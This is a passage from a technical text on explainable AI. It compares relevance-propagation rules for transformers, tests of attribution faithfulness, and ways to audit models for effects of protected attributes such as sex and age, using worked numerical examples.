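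Gradient times input loses almost all the relevance at a normalization layer. The layer subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by the standard deviation, so doubling every activation leaves the result practically unchanged, and the slope in that direction is close to zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that the fraction left is 1 − Var/(Var + ε), where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001, about a millionth of the relevance survives.

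Softmax has the same defect as the sigmoid in the credit network, in that its output is nonzero when its inputs are zero. If N tokens all have a score of 0, each still gets a weight of 1/N. Earlier adaptations of relevance propagation enforced conservation at this step. In an example from *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), which uses a passage about Mount Everest, this made the relevances reach about 10¹⁵, while more stable rules kept them between −4 and 4. The earlier adaptations could assign relevance to a score of zero, and the next step backward then divided by that zero.

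### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

Ali and colleagues' solution, CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), treats the attention weights as constants, so attention becomes a linear layer and all the relevance goes back through the values. The same approach worked best for the gates of recurrent networks. CP-LRP also treats the standard deviation in normalization layers as a constant. An analyst can run it by marking these quantities as constants in the software and computing gradient times input.

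AttnLRP handles normalization in much the same way but divides a product's relevance equally between its factors. Half the relevance goes to the values and half to the attention weights. The attention weights' half continues through the softmax to the attention scores, and each score's relevance splits equally between the query and the key. The table gives both sets of rules for an output o with relevance R, assuming each value is a single number. R(pᵢ) is the relevance of attention weight pᵢ.

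| Relevance of | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value vᵢ | (pᵢvᵢ / o) × R | ½ × (pᵢvᵢ / o) × R |
| Attention weight pᵢ | 0 | ½ × (pᵢvᵢ / o) × R |
| Attention score sᵢ | 0 | sᵢ × (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ × Σₖ R(pₖ)) |
| Query and key | 0 | Half of the score's relevance each |

The softmax formula applies gradient times input to that one step. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the formula does not conserve relevance. The justification is that the constant part of the softmax acts like a bias and may absorb some of the relevance.

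An invented example shows how the choice can matter for a protected attribute. Suppose a network scores reference letters, and its last step attends to two tokens, the candidate's name with a value of 0 and the word "excellent" with a value of 4. The attention score is 0 for "excellent" and for a man's name, but 1.1 for a woman's name. In a letter about a man, each token gets half the attention, so the letter scores 2. In a letter about a woman, the name gets 75% of the attention and "excellent" gets 25%, so the letter scores 1. Without a name, the letter would score 4.

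| Name in the letter | Score | Leave-one-out for the name | CP-LRP for the name | AttnLRP for the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's | 1 | −3 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Man's | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

CP-LRP assigns the whole score to "excellent" in both letters, although swapping the names changes the score by 1. Few real names would have a value of exactly zero, but CP-LRP omits a name's effect on attention whatever its value. AttnLRP detects that the woman's name drew attention away from the praise, though the amount is small. It misses the same effect for the man's name because the softmax formula multiplies by an attention score of 0.

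Neither way of dividing the relevance follows from the network itself. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes the division adjustable by assigning weights to the query, key and value paths that add up to 1. CP-LRP would correspond to giving the value path a weight of 1.

### A product of three numbers

Another weakness of equal division is that each number's share depends on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, which a program can compute as (2 × 3) × 4 or as 2 × (3 × 4). As with layer-wise Shapley values, the number multiplied last gets half of the total and the other two get a quarter each.

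| Method | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, all three in one step | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The table shows that AttnLRP's relevances, like those of the older rules, depend on how the network is arranged. This defect is known as a lack of implementation invariance. Leave-one-out gives 24 for each number, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. These figures add up to three times the output, so no method that conserves relevance could reproduce them. Such a method could at most match their proportions, as the single-step division does.

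The researchers then tested this on small attention networks that classified handwritten digits. They left out the softmax so that they could multiply the queries, keys and values in either order without changing the output. AttnLRP's relevances under the two orders correlated at 0.79 with each other, but at only 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical results for both orders, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so invariance alone did not make them a good substitute for it. An ordinary transformer applies the softmax between the two multiplications, so they can't be regrouped this way. The experiment therefore shows that the rule is flawed, but not how much the flaw distorts explanations of the models people use.

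### Agreement with leave-one-out on film reviews

For a more realistic comparison, You and colleagues used versions of BERT, a 12-layer language model, that were trained to recognise positive and negative film reviews. The reviews came from two datasets, SST, which consists of single sentences, and IMDB, which consists of whole reviews. For leave-one-out, they masked one token at a time.

They also ran deletion tests, which remove tokens in order of relevance and track the model's output. If the ranking is good, the output stays high when the least relevant tokens are removed first and falls quickly when the most relevant are removed first. The test's score is the gap between the two results, and a larger gap is better.

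| Data and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Least relevant first | Most relevant first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST, leave-one-out | 1 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, leave-one-out | 1 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |

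CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does on the short sentences, but the two rules are nearly equal on the long reviews. AttnLRP has the larger gap only on SST, where it is better at finding the most relevant tokens but worse at finding the least relevant. Even at the best correlation, 0.52, CP-LRP accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the leave-one-out scores.

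You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. However, CP-LRP avoids both this rule and the equal division of products, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The paper also reports that the error is concentrated in the middle and later layers. The SST results clearly support this, since treating attention weights as constants only in layers 7 to 12 raised AttnLRP's correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while doing so only in layers 1 to 6 raised it to 0.29. On IMDB, however, the same change in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while making it in the first nine raised it to 0.30.

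The results in *AttnLRP* favour its own rule more strongly, mostly on larger models. With the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMa 2, the gap on IMDB was 2.50 for AttnLRP and 1.72 for CP-LRP, whereas CP-LRP had the larger gap with BERT. In a question-answering test on Mixtral, the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this difference to Mixtral's additional softmax and multiplication steps. With Flan-T5, which has only standard attention layers, the figures were 94% and 91%.

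For an image transformer, the attention rule made little difference when the other layers used the gamma rule, with a gap of 6.19 for AttnLRP and 6.06 for CP-LRP. CP-LRP with the epsilon rule reached only 2.53. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in such models when speed is important.

### Leave-one-out as a standard

As a test of the rules, leave-one-out has the advantage that it directly measures the effect of removing a word and depends only on the model's outputs. By this test, CP-LRP is the better choice for BERT, and it is also simpler. But leave-one-out handles redundant features badly. If a letter contains both "Maria" and "she", and either word is enough for the network to treat the candidate as a woman, removing only one changes nothing, so both words get a score of zero, even though removing them together might change the result considerably.

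Redundancy may also explain why leave-one-out has a smaller gap than either propagation rule in both deletion tests. Those tests remove many tokens, so a ranking does better if it includes words whose effect appears only after others are removed. A method can therefore differ from leave-one-out either because it is wrong or because it detects an influence that single removals miss, and the correlation does not distinguish between these cases. Masked sentences may also differ from anything the model saw in training. You and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for leave-one-out, and it applies equally to deletion tests.

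AttnLRP's best argument is that queries and keys affect the output, so an explanation that always assigns them zero relevance is incomplete, as the reference letter illustrates. AttnLRP also has good deletion results on large language models, but these test how it ranks tokens by relevance rather than the size of each token's relevance, which an auditor needs to know how much a name lowered a score.

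### Relevance for word order

Attention by itself does not account for word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Some models do this by adding a list of numbers to the token's embedding. Others use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier propagation rules gave this information no relevance of its own.

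PA-LRP treats each input as a token together with its position. If the network adds a position P to an embedding E, and the sum has relevance R, the position receives P / (P + E + ε) × R. For rotary encoding, PA-LRP treats the rotation as another factor in a product, so the rotation receives half of the relevance of each rotated query and key. The method adds the positional relevance from every layer to the token's own relevance.

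Using LLaMa 2 and IMDB reviews, Bakish and colleagues started with an empty text and added tokens in order of relevance. The area under the resulting curve was 0.779 with AttnLRP, 0.796 with PA-LRP and 0.771 with positional relevance alone, so positional relevance evidently carries much of the information. PA-LRP's improvement seems to depend on how it adds up relevance, however. It keeps only positive relevances when it sums over dimensions and layers, and when the researchers removed its scheme for collecting relevance across layers, the area fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's.

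For a protected attribute, it would be better to report the two kinds of relevance separately. A name at the top of a résumé may receive positional relevance only because the network attends to the first line, whatever the name is. Summing only the positive parts also cannot show that a name counted against the candidate.

### Applying the rules to any architecture

Software for AttnLRP has needed a modified copy of each supported model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which works on unmodified models. It assigns propagation rules to 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of to whole layers. Deep-learning software already records the sequence of these operations to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP follows that record backward.

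The record omits some of the numbers that the rules require. To divide the relevance of a sum, for example, DynamicLRP needs the two numbers that were added, but the software does not store them because the gradient of a sum doesn't depend on them. DynamicLRP then creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a "promise", and continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing numbers. It then completes the division.

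DynamicLRP's 47 rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for text, images and speech. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's score of 1.46 in a deletion test and ran faster, but used more memory. Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax in that test, so the test does not measure how well their version of the softmax rule works.

A rule can cover an operation without being suitable for an audit. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to absolute values. If 5 and −4 add up to 1, the basic rule returns 5 and −4, but theirs returns 0.56 and 0.44, which gives positive relevance to the number that lowered the sum. Transformers add the output of each layer to its input, so this choice could affect many steps. Applying rules to single operations also makes the result depend on how the programmer grouped the factors in a product.

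### Words that name a social group

Ali and colleagues used CP-LRP to look for gender bias in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify film reviews. They explained the difference between the positive and negative output scores and collected the relevances of people's names. Men's and women's names had similar distributions, so they concluded that there was no consistent gender bias. The names that pushed reviews most strongly towards "positive" included "lee", "barry" and "coen", while "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro" were among those that pushed most strongly towards "negative".

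They prefer real reviews to artificial sentences with names inserted, because the model may behave unpredictably on sentences unlike its training data. But in real reviews, each name appears among different words, which affect its relevance. CP-LRP also leaves out any effect a name has on attention. Swapping a man's name for a woman's could therefore still change a review's score, even if the relevance distributions for men and women are similar.

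Another problem is that reducing a word's relevance to one number can hide the word's influence. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, each with its own relevance, and analysts usually add them up. Suppose an embedding has only two dimensions and the score is the first number minus the second. A woman's name has the embedding (1, 1) and a man's name has (1, 0). The two relevances for the woman's name are 1 and −1, which add up to 0, even though the second dimension lowers her score by 1 compared with the man's.

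| Name | Relevance of each dimension | Sum | Sum of positive parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's | +1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Man's | +1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The woman's name gets a relevance of zero because its two parts cancel, yet replacing it with the man's name would raise the score by 1. Keeping only the positive parts, as PA-LRP does, gives both names the same relevance and hides the difference. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately would preserve it. Transformers often split uncommon names into several tokens, whose relevances can also cancel when added together. The same can happen in larger totals. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026), for example, uses AttnLRP to compute total relevance over all the image tokens or all the text tokens in an input.

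A report of the relevance of a word such as "woman" or "Muslim" needs to state the attention rule, the rules for the other layers and how relevance was summed across dimensions. Propagation is unnecessary for testing only whether the word changed the model's score. Leaving out each token of a long text in turn takes a lot of compute, but removing or replacing a few known words takes one forward pass for each version.

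## Whether an attribution describes the network

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects how the network produced its output. Sarpong and Commey distinguish it from plausibility, which is the degree to which an attribution matches what a person would expect. If a résumé screener relies mainly on applicants' first names, an explanation that highlights their work experience is plausible but unfaithful.

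Researchers can't directly observe the correct attribution for a large network, so they test faithfulness in other ways. They remove the features an attribution ranks highest, scramble the network's weights, compare networks that compute the same function, or plant a cause they know the network will use. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues compared several measures of faithfulness and found that they correlated only weakly, and that a method ranked first by one measure often ranked last by another.

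### Removing features

The deletion tests for transformers removed words in order of relevance and recorded how quickly the output fell. These tests check only the ranking of the words. A stricter measure, infidelity, also checks the sizes of the attributions. It is the squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the change that occurs, averaged over many alterations of the input.

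Both kinds of test assume that the network's response to an altered input is informative about its response to the original. If a credit file records age in years and the tester "removes" age by setting it to zero, the file describes an applicant who could not exist. A change in the score may then reflect the unrealistic input rather than the influence of age. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, warn that blacking out a patch of a tissue slide creates a region that is not tissue and distorts the result. The network may also process the altered input by a different internal route than the original. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes this effect for masked images and calls it "pathway rerouting".

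The replacement value can even cause a wrong attribution to pass a test. In the earlier lender example, the score is 0.6 × income − 0.3 × woman. A tester who removes sex from a man's file by setting "woman" to 0 changes nothing, because it was already 0. The basic relevance rule gives his sex a relevance of zero, so the attribution passes, although recording him as a woman would lower his score by 0.30. The attribution and the test use the same reference value, so the test can't reveal an error caused by that value.

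Hooker and colleagues proposed a method called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to avoid the problem of unrealistic inputs. The tester deletes the highest-ranked features from all the data, trains a new network on what is left, and compares its loss of accuracy with the loss after random deletions. Incomplete files are not unusual inputs for the new network because it was trained on them, but it may rely on different features from the original network. If it infers the applicants' sex from their occupations, its accuracy will hardly fall, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the original network made little use of the sex column.

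### Randomizing the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training data and trained a network to memorise them. Such a network can exceed 95% accuracy on its training data while doing no better than chance on new data, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

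Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU, produced nearly the same heatmap no matter how much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues compare such heatmaps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without any network or training data.

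The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the signs of the attributions were considered. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions stayed similar, but the signs were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the input (or its difference from a reference), so a bright bird on a dark background stays visible regardless of what the network computes. Someone who looked only at sizes could therefore mistake attributions from a random network for a real explanation. For a protected attribute, the sign is usually what matters most, because it indicates whether the attribute raised or lowered the network's output.

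### Why some relevance rules ignore the later layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) extended the test to relevance propagation. They found that randomizing the last layers barely changed the heatmaps from several propagation rules, and they identified a mathematical reason.

The argument is simplest for the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which counts only positive contributions. The shares for one layer form a matrix, with a column for each neuron above and a row for each neuron below. No share is negative, and each column adds to 1. Passing relevance down through several layers means multiplying their matrices.

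Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 30% to the second, while the second sends 40% to the first and 60% to the second. This table shows how much relevance reaches the first neuron of a lower layer, depending on which neuron it started from.

| Layers passed | All relevance starts in neuron 1 | All relevance starts in neuron 2 | Difference (points) |
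|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| 2 | 61% | 52% | 9 |
| 3 | 58.3% | 55.6% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% | 0.2 |

Each step averages what came before, so the starting point matters less and less. After many layers, the columns of the combined matrix are all multiples of one another, so the matrix has rank 1. The same pattern then comes out at the bottom whatever relevance enters at the top, and the last layers, which determine whether the result is approval or refusal, can change only the pattern's overall size or sign.

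Negative shares can prevent this. Under the basic rule, the first neuron might send 150% of its relevance to the first neuron below and −50% to the second, while the second neuron sends −80% and 180%. The difference between the two starting points would then grow by a factor of 2.3 in each layer. (The same growth helps to explain why the basic rule's heatmaps are so noisy in deep networks.)

Sixt and colleagues proved the result for long products of non-negative matrices under mild conditions. To measure the effect in practice, they propagated pairs of random relevances down from the top of a trained network and recorded how similar each pair had become at the lower layers. They mainly tested two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

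| Rule or method | Does its heatmap lose the influence of later layers? |
|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | Yes |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | Yes |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | Considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| Basic rule in the last dense layers, alpha-beta below | Partly on VGG-16, yes on ResNet-50 |
| Basic rule | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |

The mixture in the fifth row resembles the one recommended to practitioners. On VGG-16, it let the later layers strengthen or weaken whole regions of the heatmap, but not pick out different details within them. The comparison omits the gamma rule, which approaches the rule in the first row as γ grows.

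The effect requires depth, but six layers were enough for the first rule to make random relevances almost identical, with a similarity above 0.999999. The credit network is too shallow because it has only one hidden layer. With ReLU neurons, the first rule sends age 0%, 100% and 45% of the relevance of the three hidden neurons, respectively, so the output weights still strongly affect how much age receives.

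### The case against the randomization test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replied that much of the fault lies with the test. Four of them, Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek, had helped introduce relevance propagation in 2015, so they were defending their own method, though their arguments can be checked independently.

Two tests of attribution methods gave conflicting results. The first test blurred the image patches with the highest attributions and measured how fast the predictions of three image classifiers weakened. Guided backpropagation and several relevance rules did much better on this test than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but they did worse on the second test, which randomized the networks' weights.

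One reason is how testers score the randomization test. They usually compare heatmaps using a measure of structural similarity and treat a low value as good. Binder and colleagues prove that unrelated random noise gets a very low value. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise every time would therefore rank near the top. Gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise.

Their other objection is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place, so a faithful explanation should stay partly the same. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, no choice of weights above them can make the grass affect the output. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged, and the scores of a ResNet-34 before and after randomizing one layer were clearly correlated. Even without such connections, strongly active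 neurons tend to dominate under random weights. If one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of equal size, their theorem gives a chance of about 3% that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution.

Binder and colleagues do not dispute that an explanation should change when the network changes. They conclude that the test should only establish whether randomization has an effect, and that a larger effect doesn't make one method better than another. This seems right, but it doesn't answer all the evidence against the rules in the upper part of the table, because some of the evidence from Sixt and colleagues involves no randomized network. For one photograph, the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 produced nearly the same heatmap for the "Persian cat" score as for the "King Charles spaniel" score in the same trained network, which the argument about noise cannot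 explain. Removal tests also don't all favour guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues note that in ROAR it did as badly as integrated gradients, and both did worse than a random ranking.

The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check because it highlighted the right object and produced a visibly different map for a random network. When a picture contains only one object, a method that outlines whatever is there looks correct regardless of the network.

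Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer another explanation of why these methods react so little to random weights. They show that guided backpropagation and the positive-only relevance rule both filter out negative terms during the backward pass, which makes the result more like the input. For a network with one very large hidden layer of random weights, they prove that the filtered result is approximately a copy of the input. They propose reading such a heatmap as the information that the network takes from the input, rather than as a score for each feature. That reading may suit a photograph, but it is of little use to a loan applicant who wants to know whether age counted for or against them.

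### Networks that compute the same function

Integrated gradients, exact Shapley values and plain gradients are implementation invariant, meaning that they depend only on the function a network computes. Relevance propagation can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function, as in the earlier example of the product in a transformer.

An ordinary network can show a much larger effect. One version of the credit network with ReLU neurons adds two hidden neurons that each copy the applicant's age, with outgoing weights of +5 and −5. Their contributions cancel exactly, so no applicant's score changes. A second version adds two neurons that copy income instead.

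| Network | α = 1, β = 0: age | α = 1, β = 0: income | Basic rule: age | Basic rule: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.117 | 0.354 | 0.087 | 0.384 |
| With cancelling copies of age | 0.413 | 0.057 | 0.087 | 0.384 |
| With cancelling copies of income | 0.013 | 0.458 | 0.087 | 0.384 |

The positive-only rule gives relevance to the neuron with the weight of +5 and none to its opposite. Age therefore accounts for 25% of the score in the original network, nearly 90% in the second and about 3% in the third. A developer could make age look harmless just by adding the copies of income. The basic rule is unaffected here because on a ReLU network it equals gradient times input, which depends only on the function the network computes.

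This test assumes that an attribution should describe the function a network computes, not the paths the network uses to compute it. The extra neurons do carry information about age, but no decision depends on them. A developer can move the figure from 0.013 to 0.413 without changing any decision, so it is poor evidence about those decisions.

### Planting a known cause

Another approach is to build a network that relies on a known feature. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. The tester inserts an artificial word into the training examples so that the word predicts the label, checks that the trained network relies on it, and records whether an attribution method ranks it near the top. According to *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), Bastings and colleagues found that each method's success varied with the type of shortcut inserted and was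 highly sensitive to parameter settings.

Results from *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) are somewhat more encouraging for simple planted cues. The paper tested classifiers that use an image and a text together, with a method that divides each prediction among the image, the text and their interaction. Adding a hospital marker to medical images moved the largest share from the text to the image. Comparing each prediction's shares with those of a reference population flagged every case with a planted image cue and 73.8% of those with a planted text cue, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0% of the text cues but also flagged about 4% to 7% of clean inputs. The method is not layer-wise. For flagged predictions, it also uses altered inputs to look for the content responsible.

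*Hide and Seek* (2026) varied how much a network could rely on the planted cue. The researchers added a coloured block, with one colour per class, to a share of the training images ranging from none to all, and trained a classifier at each level. Attributions to the real contents of the images should shrink as the block becomes more useful. The attributions from the paper's own method, which scores recognisable concepts instead of pixels, did shrink, with a correlation of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes.

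*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered the strength of each of 116 features inside a language model to measure its effect. SHAP and integrated gradients correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28), but their correlation with the direction was indistinguishable from zero. A language model's internal features differ greatly from columns in a credit file, but a method that detects that sex mattered without detecting whom it hurt would be a poor basis for a complaint.

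Planted cues are also easier to find than real ones, because the tester knows where to look. With real cues, the analyst has to notice a pattern across many explanations. Spectral Relevance Analysis helps by clustering relevance heatmaps, and has exposed a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the image. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on image datasets with planted cues and found that it struggled with complex features and very small groups. Both problems often arise with protected attributes, since a face or a name is a complex feature and the people concerned may be a small minority.

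Most checks of this kind still examine images one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises this practice and instead divides the images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution over a whole dataset, and compares the rankings of several models with a statistical test. This method is better at finding cues that always appear in the same place than cues that move.

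### How far the methods disagree

Two methods applied to the same prediction often give different answers. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. Sarpong and Commey also report work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which a single method, integrated gradients, could give most features opposite signs depending on whether the reference was zero or the mean.

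Some of this is harmless, because results from different methods and references are answers to different questions. It becomes a problem when a report presents one of those answers as the reason for a decision, especially if the writer could choose among six methods after seeing their results.

Agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because different methods can be mathematically equivalent. On a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input, DeepLIFT with a reference of zero, and the basic rule are the same calculation, so matching results from all three count as only one piece of evidence.

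### What a complete and linear method can fail to reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that some disagreement between attributions and a network's actual behaviour is unavoidable for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the network's output and the reference output. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The theorem's only other premise is that the class of possible models is moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy.

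Under these conditions, attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. For example, consider two hypothetical lenders that both compute a score by adding 0.5 × income to an amount that depends on age. At the first lender, that amount is 0.2 × age. At the second, it rises to 0.2 at an age of 0.4 and then keeps falling, passing through 0.1 at an age of 0.5. With a reference age of 0, age contributes +0.1 to the score of an applicant whose age is 0.5 at either lender, but being slightly older would raise the score at the first lender and lower it at the second.

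The function's values at two points determine the attribution, but the question is about its slope at one of them. A rich class of models contains functions with the same values and any slope, so no rule for interpreting the +0.1 can work for all of them. This result concerns the worst case and does not establish that attributions mislead about every network that someone actually trains. The theorem is about what follows from having two properties, both of which integrated gradients have. It therefore does not show that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once, which is how Sarpong and Commey describe it.

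Bilodeau and colleagues do not mention relevance propagation, and their result does not carry over to it directly. Suppose that each lender uses a ReLU network with a separate part for age. The basic rule multiplies the gradient by the input, so it gives age +0.10 at the first lender and −0.50 at the second. Both signs are right. The result does not apply to this rule because the rule isn't complete, and the biases at the second lender account for the missing 0.60. If the analyst restores conservation by spreading that amount over the inputs, so that the relevances add up to the score, age has to receive all of it, since no other input enters that part of the network. Age then has a relevance of +0.10 at both lenders, which no longer shows that the slopes differ.

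The theorem also assumes features that can take many values, so as stated it doesn't cover a column that records sex as 0 or 1. For such a column, a complete method whose reference differs only in sex returns the same result as the flip test. Bilodeau and colleagues advise that once someone has stated a question precisely, running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can answer it better than a complicated attribution method.

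### Checks for a protected attribute

The obvious first step for someone asking about sex or age is therefore to run a flip test on many applicants and record the scores as well as the decisions. The second lender's case shows why a test of age should use more than two values.

Free text needs more preparation, because somebody has to write the altered versions. *UNMASK* (2026) first screens for cues that are worth this effort. It takes examples where a cue suggests the wrong label and checks whether the model predicts that label more often than when the cue is absent. If the cue is a women's college on a résumé and the suggested label is "reject", the screen checks whether the model rejects good candidates from that college unusually often. This is close to an equal opportunity difference and has the same limitation, since those candidates may differ from others in ways besides the cue.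 *UNMASK* therefore follows the screen with edited texts.

Attributions can then help locate the effect inside the network or choose what to edit next. The user should compare methods that use different calculations, such as Shapley values and a relevance rule, and report each result with the reference used, such as a member of the other group or a sample of real applicants. If the relevance rule is positive-only and the network is deep, it also makes sense to explain the approval and refusal scores separately. Two nearly identical explanations would mean that the rule no longer reflects the layers that distinguish the outcomes. A developer with access to the training data can also add a penalty for one group, retrain the same kind of network, and check whether the chosen method detects the penalty.

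If an attribution and the flip test disagree about the effect of the recorded attribute, the flip test should take precedence because it measures that effect directly. However, the test leaves the applicant's occupation, working hours and first name unchanged.

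## When a protected attribute acts through other features

Career histories may differ a lot between men and women, so it is easy to construct a model that rejects far more women than men based on these histories, without using the recorded sex. It is also easy to construct one that uses the recorded sex but rejects both groups at similar rates.

### A disparity without an attribution

Suppose a lender approves every applicant who has never taken a career break and refuses the rest. Its model does not take sex as an input. Of the 100 men and 100 women who apply, 20 men and 80 women have taken a break. Breaks have no bearing on repayment, since 70% of both men and women would repay, whether or not they have taken one.

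| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| No career break, so approved | 80 | 20 |
| Would repay | 70 | 70 |
| Would repay and approved | 56 | 14 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 56/70 = 80% | 14/70 = 20% |

Sex cannot receive an attribution here because it is not an input. If the lender added a column for sex and the model did not use it, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the basic relevance rule would all give it an attribution of zero, and a flip test would show no effect on anyone. Yet the demographic parity difference and the equal opportunity difference are both −60 percentage points.

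The gap depends on both the model and the population. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) defines a disparity as a function of the model and the data distribution. If only 20 of the 100 women had taken a break, the same lender would approve 80% of each group. Each applicant's attributions, measured against the same reference applicant, would not change.

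### An attribution without a disparity

Now suppose an employer wants to hire everyone with an ability of at least 60. The employer measures ability with a test that understates women's ability by 10 points, and its model adds 10 points to every woman's result. There are 25 men and 25 women at each of four ability levels: 45, 55, 65 and 75.

| Model | Men hired | Women hired | Qualified men hired | Qualified women hired |
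|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result plus 10 for women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Test result alone | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

With the other sex as the reference, sex has an attribution of +10 for every woman and −10 for every man. The decisions also fail the flip test, because changing the recorded sex would reverse them for 50 of the 200 applicants. For example, the employer hires a woman with an ability of 65 who scores 55 on the test, but would reject her if the file recorded her as a man. However, the flip test keeps her test score fixed, so it compares her with a man whose ability is only 55.

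If sex were removed from the model, its attribution would fall to zero and the model would pass the flip test, but half as many women would be hired. Whether the law lets an employer adjust results in this way is a separate question. The attribution also can't establish that the adjustment is right, because that depends on how inaccurate the test is for women, and the model contains no evidence about this.

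### Simple and combined proxies

The career break is a simple proxy because it reveals something about sex on its own. Other features act as proxies only in combination. The name Andrea usually belongs to a man in Italy and to a woman in Germany, so an applicant's first name and country of birth may together reveal their sex even when neither does alone. Deleting suspicious columns one at a time can easily miss such a pair.

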